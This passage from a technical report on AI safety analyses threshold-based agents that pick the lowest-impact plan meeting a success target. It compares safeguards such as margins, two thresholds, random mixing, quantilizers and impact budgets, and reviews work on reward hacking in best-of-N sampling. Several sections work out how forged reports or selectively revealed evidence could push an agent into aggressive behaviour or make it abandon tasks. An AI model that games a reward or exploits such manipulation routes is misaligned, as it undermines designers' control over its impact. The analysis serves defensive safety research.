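If the agent's behaviour changes gradually, selection has much less power. An honest inspection can spread out the agent's beliefs but can't change their average. Spreading them out helps the informant only where the informant's payoff is convex in the agent's belief, meaning that the average payoff at two beliefs is higher than the payoff at the belief halfway between them. If the payoff is linear or concave across the whole range of beliefs, the informant gains nothing from any inspection.

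Suppose the agent buys extra precautions in proportion to its doubts, and a supplier's profit is 1 minus the success term at a width of 0.02. When the agent's estimate is 0.96, the supplier's profit without any inspection is 0.38. The most profitable inspection for the supplier moves the estimate to either 0.928 or 1 and raises the average profit to 0.45. If the estimate starts at 0.92, where the profit curve is concave, no honest inspection raises the supplier's average profit.

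Suppose an informant wants to reassure this agent, the informant's payoff is the success term itself, and the agent's estimate of success starts at 0.76. The informant then does best by revealing the whole truth, because the success term still rises steeply enough near certainty that a chance of full confidence is worth more than a larger chance of a barely adequate estimate. With a sharp threshold, the informant did best by letting some incomplete batches pass.

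### Experiments with low-impact agents

The closest experiments use the opposite order of priorities. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) put a threshold on impact and let the agent pursue its task within that limit. The agent receives a penalty calculated directly from changes in the state of its environment, so nobody has to list the side effects to avoid. The researchers compared ordinary Q-learning with several action-selection rules based on lexicographic orders. To imitate a badly specified goal, they judged the agents by a performance measure that the agents never saw. They also found that noisy estimates interfere with non-linear selection rules, a previously unreported problem.

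Other researchers later tested smooth scores on four small grid tasks from that work. In two, the agent delivers bottles and may drop one on the way, but the bottles can break in only one of these tasks. In the third, the agent can take a shortcut through doors but should close them behind it. In the fourth, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way without pushing the box into a corner, where it would be stuck.

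The most successful smooth score was a form of soft maximin, which gives extra weight to whichever objective is doing worst without ignoring the others. It transforms the value x of each objective and adds up the results:

- If x is positive, it counts as ln(x + 1), so further gains matter less and less.
- If x is zero or negative, it counts as 1 − e⁻ˣ, so losses matter more and more.

The researchers trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated the experiment 100 times. The table gives average performance on the hidden measure, where higher is better.

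| Task | Linear, during training | Soft maximin, during training | Threshold, during training | Linear, after training | Soft maximin, after training | Threshold, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.8 | 28.0 | 27.1 | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | −0.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −15.0 | −10.3 | 10.8 | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

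The soft-maximin agent did better than the threshold agent during training in three of the four tasks, but this advantage disappeared after training. In the fourth task, Sokoban, it did much worse both during and after training. The gradual trade-off therefore seems to have helped the agent learn without improving its final policy.

The threshold agent probably started slowly in the breakable-bottles task because it explored at random during training. The random moves made every way of finishing the task appear to carry an unacceptable risk of breaking a bottle. An agent holding two bottles could therefore neither put one down nor go on until exploration declined. The soft-maximin agent always gave the task some weight, so it kept moving.

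The researchers tested whether smoothness itself was responsible by rounding the objectives' values into steps before applying the soft-maximin score. In the breakable-bottles task, performance declined as the steps became larger, and with the largest steps it was worse than the threshold agent's. In the unbreakable-bottles task, however, larger steps in the impact value slightly improved performance.

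A smooth score still needs tuning. When the researchers multiplied the impact penalty by ten in Sokoban, the soft-maximin agent matched the threshold agent's score of 40 after training. When they multiplied it by a hundred, the soft-maximin agent's performance during training fell from 10.9 to 3.8. The threshold agent had an advantage because its threshold was already tuned to these tasks. The researchers expected it to lose more performance when the scale changed, but the evidence was mixed. In about half of the 16 versions with a rescaled penalty, the two agents did not differ significantly during training, and the soft-maximin agent did better in most of the others.

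These experiments provide little evidence about flips, because they didn't measure how small errors in a success estimate change an agent's impact. Soft maximin also lacks the error bound of the logistic score. Its slope for negative values is e⁻ˣ, which is about 20 at x = −3 and grows without limit as x falls. A small error about an objective that already scores badly can therefore have a large effect on the agent's choice.

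### Bounded rewards and where to apply the curve

The same researchers compared soft maximin with an older score with an upper limit. An agent had to balance food and drink, and could also collect gold. As the reward for each visit to the gold rose from 0.1 to 1.6, the agent using the older score first visited more often, then less. Its visits peaked at rewards between 0.2 and 0.4, because above that it needed fewer visits to get nearly all the value gold could offer. The soft-maximin agent, whose score for gains has no upper limit, collected far more gold and gave up a little food and drink to do so.

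Like a cap on the outcome, a bounded score doesn't make an agent content with a 95% chance of success. If a capped goal can only succeed or fail, and f is any function applied to the outcome, the average score is

f(failure) + q × ( f(success) − f(failure) )

which is linear in q however curved f is. The logistic score in this section behaves differently because it applies the curve to q itself.

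The distinction would also apply to a language model trained with bounded rewards. A developer could pass the score for each answer through a logistic curve, so that an excellent answer earns hardly more than a good one, which would weaken the incentive to seek extreme scores. But if training maximises the average reward, the model still gains by raising the probability of a good answer, and an added penalty for impact would trade off against that probability at a fixed rate.

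Applying a curve to averages causes a problem that Vamplew and colleagues call value function interference. An agent that stores only the average result of each action can't tell which outcomes produced it. In one of their examples, an action has two equally likely outcomes, each worth 9 to the user, but the curve values their average at only 5. The agent therefore prefers an alternative worth 7. In tests with learning rates of 0.7 or less, all but one training run settled on this worse alternative.

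A designer may want a curved penalty for impact, one that grows faster than impact itself, so that rare disasters count heavily. An agent that stores only average impact can't apply this penalty correctly, because it can't distinguish a certain impact of 500 from an even chance of 0 or 1,000. The success term avoids this problem because the designer wants it to depend on the average. For the penalty, Vamplew and colleagues suggest having the agent learn the whole distribution of outcomes. They also discuss computing the score, including the curved penalty, as results accumulate and training the agent on that single number, but the agent would then lose its separate estimates for each objective, which make its choices easier to explain.

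## Margins, two thresholds, random mixing and limits on pursuit

A designer can also keep the threshold and change how the agent behaves around it. The agent can demand a margin above the threshold, use a second and lower threshold for abandoning a plan, choose between plans at random, or stop when only high-impact plans remain. (Calculations with the running example are again illustrations.)

### A safety margin

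With a margin of two standard errors, a plan qualifies only if its success estimate minus twice the standard error is at least 0.95. This protects against plans that pass by luck. A plan that truly succeeds 93% of the time has a 5.9% chance of reaching 0.95 in 400 simulated runs. With the margin, it has to reach about 0.97, and its chance of passing falls to about 0.04%. If the agent tests 100 such plans, the chance that at least one passes drops from nearly 100% to about 4%.

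But the margin also rules out the quiet plan. Even if the agent estimates its success probability correctly at 0.96, the standard error is 0.0098, and

0.96 − 2 × 0.0098 ≈ 0.940

which is too low. Only a lucky estimate of about 0.97 would be enough, so the agent rejects the quiet plan about 80% of the time, compared with 15% without the margin. The aggressive plan passes easily, because its estimate is 0.999 and its standard error is only about 0.0016. Caution about success therefore makes the agent more aggressive.

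Running more simulations reduces this problem. With the margin, the quiet plan needs about 7,200 runs to pass 99% of the time, compared with 2,080 without it. But an agent that minimises impact will also give up any success probability beyond the margin. Its plan will then only just pass, and will be about as likely to fail as to pass when tested on a fresh set of runs.

Standard errors measure only sampling error, so this margin doesn't cover errors from a biased simulator or an overconfident agent. Covering the 13-point overconfidence of the better-calibrated language models would require an estimated success probability of 1.08, which is impossible.

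A margin makes it harder to trick the agent into accepting a plan that is too unreliable, but easier to provoke it into abandoning one that is reliable enough. An outsider may be able to provoke it without lowering the estimated success rate. Suppose the agent has records of 400 trials of a quiet plan, of which 390 succeeded. The estimate is 0.975, which passes with the margin. If someone deletes 280 records at random and leaves 117 successes in 120 trials, the estimate is still 0.975, but the standard error rises to 0.014 and the plan fails the test.

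Similar caution is less risky when rejecting an option has no drastic consequence. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which performance first rises and then falls as N grows. It proposes pessimism as a remedy, without retraining the reward model. It also reports earlier findings that ensembles of reward models reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. If pessimism rules out one answer, the system picks another of the N, whereas an agent with a threshold turns aggressive if it rules out its only quiet plan.

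Giuseppi and Pietrabissa add caution in a different way. Their controller checks each constraint for every possible starting state, instead of on average across them. Suppose the quiet plan succeeds 99% of the time under easy conditions and 93% under equally common hard ones. The 96% average is enough, but an agent that checks each case separately would turn aggressive whenever conditions were hard. Their method also lets a designer change the thresholds without retraining the networks, so the designer could adjust a margin after seeing how the agent behaves.

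### Two thresholds

Hysteresis prevents false alarms by adding a margin below the success threshold. The agent stops pursuing the goal when its success estimate reaches 0.95 and resumes only if the estimate falls below 0.93. Under the plan-selection rule, the agent would similarly adopt only a plan whose success estimate is at least 0.95, and keep it until that estimate falls below 0.93.

For the quiet plan, 0.93 is about three standard errors below the true success probability. The chance of a false alarm at each check falls from about 15% to about 0.1%, and the chance of at least one in 100 checks with fresh runs falls from near certainty to about 10%. (An exact binomial count gives 0.18% and 16%.)

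The second threshold also reduces false alarms for a plan whose true success probability is exactly 0.95, which more simulation alone could not do. With the lower threshold at 0.93, about 645 runs reduce the chance of a false alarm to 1% per check. But the agent must not be allowed to switch to another plan just because that plan reaches 0.93. Otherwise it would give up the margin between the thresholds to reduce its impact, and end up with a plan exactly at the lower threshold.

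The drawback is that the agent accepts a higher risk of failure. If the quiet plan's true success probability drops to 0.935 after the agent adopts it, the agent keeps following the plan, even though the designer asked for 0.95.

To provoke the agent with false evidence, a manipulator now has to lower the estimate by 0.03 instead of 0.01. An honest informant who selects true evidence can provoke it with probability

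(1 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.93) ≈ 0.57

compared with 0.80 for a single threshold. But a single successful push can have lasting effects. Suppose an agent in pursuit has an honest estimate of 0.94, and a forged report briefly raises it to 0.95. The agent becomes quiet. When it discovers the forgery its estimate returns to 0.94, and it stays quiet, because 0.94 is above the lower threshold. With a single threshold, it would have resumed pursuit.

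Control engineers have studied hysteresis for decades and have proved more about it than about most other remedies for sudden switching. *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems* (Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, 2003) considers a supervisor that chooses among m controllers, each suited to a different model of a process that is only partly known. The supervisor keeps a running score of each model's prediction errors, with recent errors counting more. It switches controllers only when the current model's score is at least 1 + h times the lowest score, where h is the hysteresis constant.

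If one of the models is exactly right and there is no noise, the switching eventually stops. With noise it typically never stops, but the average time between switches is, apart from a fixed number of extra switches, at least

log(1 + h) / (2λm)

where λ sets how quickly old errors lose weight. Raising h from 0.1 to 1 makes this guaranteed average about seven times as long. So does cutting λ to a seventh, which gives the supervisor a longer memory, much as pooling old simulations does for the agent.

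Fast switching can make a system unstable even if each controller would be stable on its own. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching among stable linear systems preserves stability if it is slow enough on average, even if a few switches come in quick succession. Earlier proofs for hysteresis mostly relied on switching eventually stopping, which noise usually prevents.

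A designer could instead impose a minimum time between switches. Hespanha and colleagues point out that the current controller's performance may then become unacceptable before the supervisor is allowed to replace it. Under such a rule, a capped-goal agent that turned aggressive because of a false alarm would have to stay aggressive for the full minimum time.

The guarantees assume a linear process, and a set of controllers that includes a stabilising one for every model the process might fit. The noise must be bounded, but it can otherwise take any form, even one chosen by an adversary, and the designer doesn't need to know the bound. Under these conditions, the theorems guarantee that the system's signals stay bounded. But one of the two modes of an agent with a threshold may be harmful by design, and limiting how often the agent switches doesn't limit the damage from a single irreversible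 switch.

### Choosing at random

Instead of switching completely to the aggressive plan, the agent can choose it with just enough probability to make up the shortfall. Suppose it estimates the quiet plan's success probability at 0.94. If it chooses the aggressive plan with probability x, its overall chance of success is

0.94 × (1 − x) + 0.999x

which equals 0.95 when x is about 0.17.

| Success estimate for the quiet plan | Probability of choosing the aggressive plan | Expected impact |
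|---|---|---|
| 0.951 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.949 | 0.02 | 21 |
| 0.945 | 0.09 | 94 |
| 0.94 | 0.17 | 170 |
| 0.93 | 0.29 | 291 |
| 0.90 | 0.51 | 506 |

The expected impact no longer jumps from 1 to 1,000 when the estimate crosses 0.95, but the actual impact is still 1,000 whenever the agent draws the aggressive plan. At an estimate of 0.94, this happens 17% of the time even if the estimate is correct, which is a serious risk if the aggressive plan is catastrophic.

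Noise does less harm, because most false alarms leave the estimate only slightly below the threshold. With 400 runs, the agent has about a 1.4% chance of ending up with the aggressive plan at each check, compared with 15% under the original rule. But if it draws again at each of 100 checks, it has about a 75% chance of drawing the aggressive plan at least once.

False evidence also has less effect. A manipulator who pushes the estimate from 0.96 to 0.949 has only a 2% chance of triggering aggressive behaviour, and would have to push it to about 0.90 for an even chance. An informant who selects true evidence has the best chance of provoking the agent with an inspection that leaves the estimate at either about 0.90 or 1. This works about 20% of the time overall, compared with 80% under the original rule. Someone who could predict or control the random draw would get around this protection.

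The agent also has to abide by the draw. Suppose the draw selects the quiet plan, which the agent estimates has a 0.94 chance of success. That is below the threshold, so if the agent applied its rule again, it would draw again. After ten draws, the chance that it has drawn the aggressive plan at least once is 84%.

### Aspirations

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this repetition by having the agent remember a target and update it as events unfold. The user gives the agent an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more measures, and the agent fulfils it without maximising anything. For example, an aspiration to buy ten pieces of fruit can allow any mixture of apples and oranges at an average price of at most one euro.

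A threshold on probability is a special case. If a measure is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, its expected total is the probability of the event. The user can then ask for a probability of at least α for desired events and at most β for undesired ones.

With a single measure, each step works roughly as follows:

- The agent picks a candidate action freely, perhaps because it looks safe, and works out which expected totals it could still reach after that action.
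- If the target is out of reach, it picks a second action that misses in the other direction, and mixes the two so that their average is on target. The free choice gets as much probability as possible.
- It draws one of the actions, carries it out and remembers the target that belongs to that action.
- When it sees what happened, it adopts a new target for the new situation. These new targets, weighted by the probabilities of the situations, average to the previous one.

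In the running example, an agent with an estimate of 0.94 and a target of 0.95 would make the quiet plan its free choice and use the aggressive plan to make up the difference, in the same proportions as before. If it draws the quiet plan, its target becomes 0.94, so it has no reason to draw again.

Remembering a target has the same drawback as keeping to any earlier plan. In the earlier example, there is a 2% risk of a power cut that would ruin either plan, so an agent with a target of 0.95 needs a success probability of 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, if the power stays on. It therefore chooses the aggressive plan about 24% of the time, even after it learns that the power is safe and the quiet plan has a 0.96 chance of success.

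Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any feasible aspiration in expectation, assuming it has a correct model of a finite environment in which no situation recurs. The proof doesn't cover incorrect models, so noise in the success estimate could still put the true probability outside the target. The agent also has no solution when the target is infeasible. For example, if the user limits the probability of an impact above 100 to 5%, an agent whose quiet plan succeeds with probability 0.94 can reach a success probability of only about 0.943, and no mixture of plans meets both the target and the limit.

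The freedom to choose candidate actions lets the designer add other safety criteria. One is to stay close to a default policy learned from people doing similar tasks. Another is to avoid situations from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, through an internal failure or on purpose. Dima and colleagues advise against minimising such quantities outright, because extreme optimisation of a flawed measure is the problem they set out to avoid. They suggest choosing actions at random, with better-scoring actions more likely to be chosen. Under the plan-selection rule, the agent always looks for the plan with the lowest measured impact, which is the kind of minimisation they warn against.

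### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers also choose at random, but from a distribution of actions the designer already trusts, such as the actions a person might take. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 10%, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains in *New paper* (2015).

The guarantee comes from simple counting. As Carey (2019) restates it in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, a quantilizer that draws from the top share s of the trusted distribution chooses any action at most 1/s times as often as that distribution does. If the trusted distribution produces the aggressive plan once in 10,000 draws, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it at most once in 1,000, so the plan adds at most 1 unit to the expected impact.

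This limit holds whatever the agent believes about its chances of success. Noise, forged reports and selected evidence can change the ranking, but they can't make the aggressive plan more than ten times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. To exceed the limit, an outsider would have to corrupt that distribution.

The protection depends on fixing the share of actions and letting the cut-off for the success estimate move. If the designer instead lets the agent draw from every trusted action with a success estimate of at least 0.95, the guarantee is lost. If only one trusted action in 1,000 qualifies, the aggressive plan can make up 10% of the draws. If false evidence then disqualifies every other qualifying action, the agent chooses the aggressive plan every time. With a fixed share, the designer has to accept whatever chance of success the top 10% gives, which may be far below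 0.95 for a hard task.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives a related guarantee for agents that see false rewards in some states. If an agent spreads its time evenly over N states that each appear to give a reward of at least δ, and c of them are corrupt and really give nothing, its average true reward is at least

(1 − c/N) δ

With 5 corrupt states in 100 and an apparent reward of 0.9, this is 0.855. A maximiser could spend all its time in one of the corrupt states. In more realistic environments the guarantee can be much weaker, because an agent typically spends little time in high-reward states.

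A quantilizer can also lose its protection in several ways:

- Taylor's guarantee assumes that whatever the utility function overlooks can only make things worse, or has a limited upside. Carey shows that it fails if the overlooked part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. A large hidden benefit in low-ranked actions could then hide a large harm in the top-ranked ones, because the two cancel out in the average.
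- Quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI. Each draw can multiply the probability of an action by 10, so a particular series of ten actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely.
- *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions come from. It also warns that a designer can keep adjusting the share and see apparent improvements while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

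Sources also disagree about whether a quantilizer would build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if its trusted distribution gives a low probability to handing decisions to a maximiser. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both can be right, because the distribution can make such a step unlikely even though the agent has no aim of avoiding it.

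Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for moving to the right. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and in the third, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximised the reward exploited it in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better. With the hopping robot, a quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of human demonstrations did substantially better than simple imitation of the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than simple imitation in the other two tasks. Taylor's guarantee applied only in the pinball task.

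Researchers have recently used similar methods to make best-of-N sampling safer. Soft best-of-N draws an answer at random, favouring those with higher scores, so an overrated answer doesn't automatically win. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a designer has to tune both N and the strength of the preference for high scores. It proposes drawing N at random instead, which leaves one setting to tune and comes very close to the theoretically best balance between high scores and staying near the model's usual answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested four strengths of preference on robots over 60 cases. No single setting was best for both safety and task performance under every kind of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

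### A limit on pursuit

The most direct protection is an impact budget, which allows the agent to use only plans whose impact is within a fixed limit. If none of these plans has a high enough success estimate, the agent stops or asks its operators what to do.

Suppose the impact budget is 100. If the agent wrongly estimates the quiet plan's success probability at 0.949, it can't switch to the aggressive plan, whose impact of 1,000 is over budget, so it stops. The error then prevents a task that would probably have succeeded. In the continuous range of plans, where impact is 1/(1 − p), the agent can still respond to pessimistic estimates by choosing surer plans. Its impact reaches the budget when its estimates are 0.04 too low, and if they are any lower, it gives up.

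The agent would give up often. With 400 fresh runs, it has a 15% chance of wrongly abandoning the quiet plan at each check, and over 100 checks it is almost certain to do so. Adding the second threshold at 0.93 reduces this to about 10%, so it makes sense to combine the two remedies. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that a decision-maker can always ensure safety by never acting, but that this has no practical use. Stopping may even be unsafe if the agent is halfway through a job, such as moving a heavy load.

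A budget also changes how an agent with foresight treats information. An agent without a budget would accept almost 40 units of impact to avoid the conclusive test of the quiet plan, but an agent with a budget of 100 takes the test willingly. If the test shows that the plan will fail, the agent can stop before starting, so its chance of success stays at 0.96 and its average impact falls slightly. It still avoids the partial test that leaves the estimate at 0.975 or 0.945, because after that test it would stop half the time and its overall chance of success would be only about 0.49. But it can add at most 99 units of impact to avoid the partial test.

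A manipulator who wants aggressive behaviour no longer gains much by lowering the success estimate. But lowering it works as well as ever for one who only wants the agent to fail, as a business rival might. False evidence that lowers the estimate by slightly more than 0.01 makes the agent give up, and an honest informant can achieve this almost 80% of the time.

Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's controller suggests a less fragile alternative. When it can't meet all its constraints, it keeps acting, meeting as many as it can in order of priority and then getting as close as possible to meeting the next one. If the impact budget comes first and the success threshold second, an agent following this rule chooses the plan most likely to succeed within the budget whenever none reaches the threshold. In the running example, it would carry on with the quiet plan at 0.949, or even at 0.80, so small errors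 in the success estimate, or small manipulations of it, wouldn't change its behaviour. With more plans to choose from, an error could still raise the agent's impact to just under 100, and the agent would sometimes use its impact budget on tasks that are unlikely to succeed.

Either version also adds a threshold on estimated impact, so a plan with an impact of 99 is allowed but one with 101 isn't. The aggressive plan gets through if the agent underestimates the plan's impact tenfold. That is a much larger error than the 0.01 that matters for the success estimate, but an impact measure that overlooks some kind of harm could easily produce it. Ten tasks with a budget of 100 each can have a total impact of 1,000, so the designer again has to decide how to group tasks.

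A designer can reduce the risk of underestimating impact by using a cautious upper bound. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives such bounds for an agent that considers several theories of the world, one of which is true. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm is never more than the largest value, over all the theories, of

(current probability of the theory × chance of harm if it is true) / (δ × initial probability of the true theory)

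If harm means exceeding the impact budget, this margin is in the safer direction, because more uncertainty makes the agent stop instead of becoming aggressive.

It is also very demanding. Suppose the true theory's initial probability is 0.1, which the designer would have to guess, and δ is 0.05. The divisor is then 0.005. If the designer allows at most a 5% chance of harm, a theory that predicts that harm is certain blocks the plan if its current probability is above 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. Anyone who could make the agent give such a theory a probability slightly above that could stop the agent from acting.

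### The four remedies compared

The table shows the effect of applying each remedy separately to the quiet plan, whose true success probability is 0.96, with 400 fresh runs per check. "Random mixing" means mixing the quiet and aggressive plans, and the budget is the version that stops.

| Remedy | Noise | False evidence | Selected true evidence | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% chance of turning aggressive at each check | A push of just over 0.01 provokes the agent | Provokes it up to 80% of the time | None |
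| Margin of two standard errors | About 80% chance of turning aggressive, but few inadequate plans pass | Harder to reassure falsely, easier to provoke | Withholding records at random can be enough to provoke it | Needs far more simulation to keep a quiet plan |
| Second threshold at 0.93 | 0.1% chance of turning aggressive | A push of just over 0.03 provokes it, and false reassurance can last | Provokes it up to 57% of the time | Tolerates a failure rate of up to 7% |
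| Random mixing | 1.4% chance of turning aggressive | The chance of provoking it grows with the push | Provokes it about 20% of the time | Little, but it sometimes turns aggressive even when its estimates are correct |
| Impact budget of 100 | 15% chance of giving up | A push of just over 0.01 makes it give up | Makes it give up as much as 80% of the time | Abandons tasks it could have completed |
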